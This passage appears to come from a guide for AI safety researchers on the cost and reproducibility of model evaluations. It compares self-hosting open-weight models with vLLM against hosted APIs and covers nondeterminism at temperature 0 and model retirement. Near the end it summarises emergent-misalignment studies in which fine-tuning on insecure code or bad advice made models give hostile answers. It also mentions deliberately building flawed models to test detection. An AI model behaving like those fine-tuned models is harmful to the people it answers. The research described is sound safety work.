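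Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500 for accounts on its Start tier and $1,000 on its Build tier. Caching lowers the cost of the 100 runs from above both caps to below both.

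## When is it worth running an open-weight model yourself?

Small hosted models are now so cheap that running an open-weight model yourself rarely saves money on a single evaluation. It can save money for a team that has free access to GPUs or enough work to keep a rented one busy for weeks. The stronger reasons to do it are that the team can keep an exact copy of the model, make its answers repeatable, retrain it and study its internals.

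### How vLLM keeps a GPU busy

Decode is inefficient with a single request, but with 100 requests, each fetch of the model's parameters produces 100 tokens instead of one. vLLM therefore processes many requests together in a server batch, the group of requests on the GPU at one moment. (It has nothing to do with a batch endpoint.)

Older servers kept each batch together until its longest answer was complete. If seven answers of 500 tokens shared a batch with one of 4,000, seven of the eight places stayed empty most of the time. vLLM instead updates the batch after every step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones.

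The KV cache limits how many requests fit in memory at once. Older software reserved enough memory for the longest answer each request might need, and most of that space stayed empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon et al., 2023), which introduced vLLM, found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in existing systems held actual tokens. vLLM divides the memory into small pages, normally 16 tokens each, and assigns a new page only when a request needs it. In the paper's tests, this gave two to four times the throughput of earlier systems.

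Requests that begin with the same text can also share pages. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, needs 144 KiB of cache per token. An 80 GB H100 that has loaded the model has room for roughly 370,000 tokens. It can hold about 120 requests from example A if each stores all of its 3,000 tokens, or nearly 370 if they share the 2,000-token prompt. Storing a prefix carries no surcharge, and the prefix stays in memory until vLLM needs the space.

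### What a million tokens cost

The cost of self-hosting depends on the price of the GPU and how much it generates:

cost per million output tokens = GPU price per hour ÷ millions of tokens generated per hour

Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Advertised prices can be higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, while transactions averaged $2.74 on another index. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

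For throughput, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by an American AI company, offers a simple measurement. Running Qwen3-8B on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. That is roughly 3,850 tokens per second, or 13.8 million per hour. The post does not name the GPU, so the table assumes an H100:

| Share of rented time at full speed | Cost per million output tokens at $2.95 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
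|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.21 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $0.43 | $0.65 |
| 10% | $2.13 | $3.25 |

Hosted models are cheap. In December 2026, Anthropic charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's half-price Flex rates for GPT-6 Luna imply the same standard prices. If we count only output tokens, a GPU rented at $2.95 an hour has to run at full speed 43% of the time to match the $0.50 price, and 85% of the time to match the batch price of $0.25. At $4.50 an hour, it cannot match the batch price even if it runs at full speed all the time.

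Example A would cost $5.00 on Haiku 5.5, or $2.50 through the batch endpoint. Generating the answers on the rented GPU would take about 22 minutes at the measured speed. Reading the prompts, loading the model and doing a test run could easily bring the rental to an hour, or $2.95. Half a day of a researcher's time for the setup costs far more than the API calls or the GPU rental. Nearly all of the saving from the original $200 comes from using a smaller model, which a team can do without running a server.

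Running a model yourself saves little, even on very large jobs. At full speed, one GPU would take 30 days to generate 10 billion tokens and cost about $2,130. The same output from Haiku 5.5 would cost $2,500 at batch prices.

Idle time can wipe out the difference. An H100 left on by mistake from Friday evening to Monday morning costs about $186. Agents also leave a GPU idle while their tools run, unless enough agents run in parallel to fill the gaps. But a university group with its own cluster may pay nothing for an extra hour, and the main drawback is waiting in a queue.

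GPUs can also be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for all types of GPU in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

### Larger models need several GPUs

An 8-billion-parameter model fits easily on one GPU, but many safety experiments need a more capable model. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Two H100s can hold it, but that leaves only about 20 GB for the KV cache, and a single agent needs about 31 GiB by the last call of example B.

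Four H100s have room for about five such agents at once and cost $11.80 an hour. On Haiku 5.5, 100 runs of example B cost about $37 without prompt caching and $6 with it. The four GPUs would have to finish all 100 runs in about half an hour to match the $6 cost.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At one byte per parameter, the 70B model takes up about 70 GB. But quantisation can change the model's answers, so a team should report the precision it used and keep it the same in every condition.

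A middle option is to pay a company such as Together AI or Fireworks to host the open-weight model. The team then has no servers to set up, and because these companies charge by the token, it pays nothing for idle GPUs. It can also switch hosts or move to its own GPUs later. However, the host controls the serving software, which can affect the results.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

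The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but in practice they often get different ones.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

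A server's answers to the same prompt can vary because its batch size varies. GPU software splits long sums differently for small and large batches, because that is faster, so the number of other requests on the server affects the rounding in each answer's calculations. Usually this makes no difference, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the model generates afterwards then builds on a different text. The variation is often attributed to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel parts finish, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU gets exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data.

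To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the Qwen3-8B test went from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with an improved attention routine. At $2.95 an hour, the 42-second version raises the cost per million tokens from $0.21 to $0.34.

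vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, which was still in beta in November 2026, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. The researcher turns it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` before starting the server. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, but not the Qwen3-235B model from the Feynman experiment. vLLM warns that the mode may be slower and gives no figure, so a team should time it on its own workload. SGLang, another open-source server, offers a deterministic mode based on the same fix, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.

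vLLM's mode also reproduces answers at temperatures above 0 if the team fixes the seed, the number that starts the random choices. A team can draw five different samples with five seeds and get the same five again next month. A different GPU or software version may still change the results, so the team should record both.

In a large evaluation, rounding adds little to the variation that random sampling already causes. Agents are more sensitive to rounding because one different token can change a command and then the rest of the run. With exact repeatability, the team can replay a strange run and find out what caused it, as long as the tools also return the same results. Exact repeatability doesn't make a measurement more certain, because 1,000 identical answers provide no more information than one.

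### When hosted models change or disappear

Users of a hosted model cannot control its serving software or keep the model after the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software projects cope with retirements, cites trackers that put the typical lifetime of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down only three months later, on 14 January 2027.

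Publishing a paper can take longer than that. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 uses of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of those uses, the provider had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after its retirement.

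Hosts can withdraw open-weight models too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently eight such models identified the structure of a prompt, using a single commercial host. Measurement finished on 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the host withdrew four of the eight models, including the one in second place, so nobody can rerun the study as designed.

Anyone can still download weights for these models, but Sarkar could not verify which weights the host had served, so a new run on a downloaded copy might differ for reasons nobody could trace. He could recheck his analysis only because he had saved 293 raw outputs, and he estimates that half the paper would otherwise have been impossible to check. A response store protects the data in the same way, but researchers cannot use it to answer new questions about a model that is gone.

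The same weights can also give different results on different hosts. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b through many hosts on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The model scored 93% on several hosts, but 83% on Amazon and 80% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium effort. The 13-point difference is larger than many of the effects safety researchers try to measure.

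A team that uses a host should therefore choose one and stay with it for the whole experiment. It can also rent a GPU for a few hours, run a few hundred questions on its own copy of the model and compare the scores with the host's. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the usual causes are quantisation, the template that formats the conversation, and settings that the host ignores.

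Open weights remove only one obstacle to reproducing a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) began with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to LLMs. The others were the same as in the rest of the field, and eight studies did not name the model they had used. A team that wants others to repeat its work should archive the weights together with the prompts, code, settings and software versions.

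### What open weights allow

Some experiments are possible only with open weights, because commercial APIs do not give access to a model's activations (the numbers it computes in each layer). With open weights, a researcher can read the activations to look for signs of deception, or change them and observe how the model's behaviour changes. A common approach is to generate transcripts with vLLM, which is built for speed, and then analyse them with more flexible software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. Running the model locally also lets a team keep sensitive questions on its own computers.

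Another reason to run a model yourself is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Safety researchers use it to create models with a known flaw, then test whether their methods can detect the flaw. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning API to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models also stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so a version of GPT-4.1 trained in the first days of January 2027 would work for less than two weeks.

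Running a model yourself rules out the strongest models, which are available only through APIs. A behaviour that depends on advanced abilities, such as recognising a test or planning a long deception, may be rare or absent in a small model. Not finding it there is weak evidence that the strongest models lack it.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, tested the same effect on closed and open-weight models. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open-weight models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, but much less often.

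Part of that gap came from the training data. Later in 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reported training open-weight models on other material, such as bad medical advice. Rates reached up to 40%, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. Other groups can still repeat and extend the open-weight experiments. But new organisations have been unable to repeat the GPT-4o experiment since May 2026, and the standard API will no longer offer the model after 14 January 2027.

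### Developing locally and testing on the hosted model

A team can develop an experiment on a local model and run only the final version on a hosted one. vLLM's server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so the team can often use the same program for both by changing the server address and model name.

Most early mistakes have nothing to do with how capable the model is. A tool may crash, a script may misread the answers, or a scoring rule may count refusals as errors. Testing for these mistakes with 200 questions from example A costs $4 each time on Claude Opus 5.5, so 50 tests cost $200, as much as the full evaluation. The same tests cost almost nothing on a local GPU that is already running. A team without one can run all 50 on Haiku 5.5 for about $5.

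The hosted model still needs its own pilot. It may reason for longer than the local model, refuse more often or format its tool calls differently, so you cannot predict its bill or error rate from a local trial. Prompts refined on one model may also suit that model better than another, which would bias a comparison between them.

In long projects, it can make sense to run the judge locally even when the model under test is hosted. If the provider retires or changes a hosted judge partway through, scores from before and after are no longer comparable. A local judge with fixed weights and software can score every transcript in the same way, including those from models released a year later. A small judge may miss subtle misconduct, so the team should first compare the judge's scores with human ratings.
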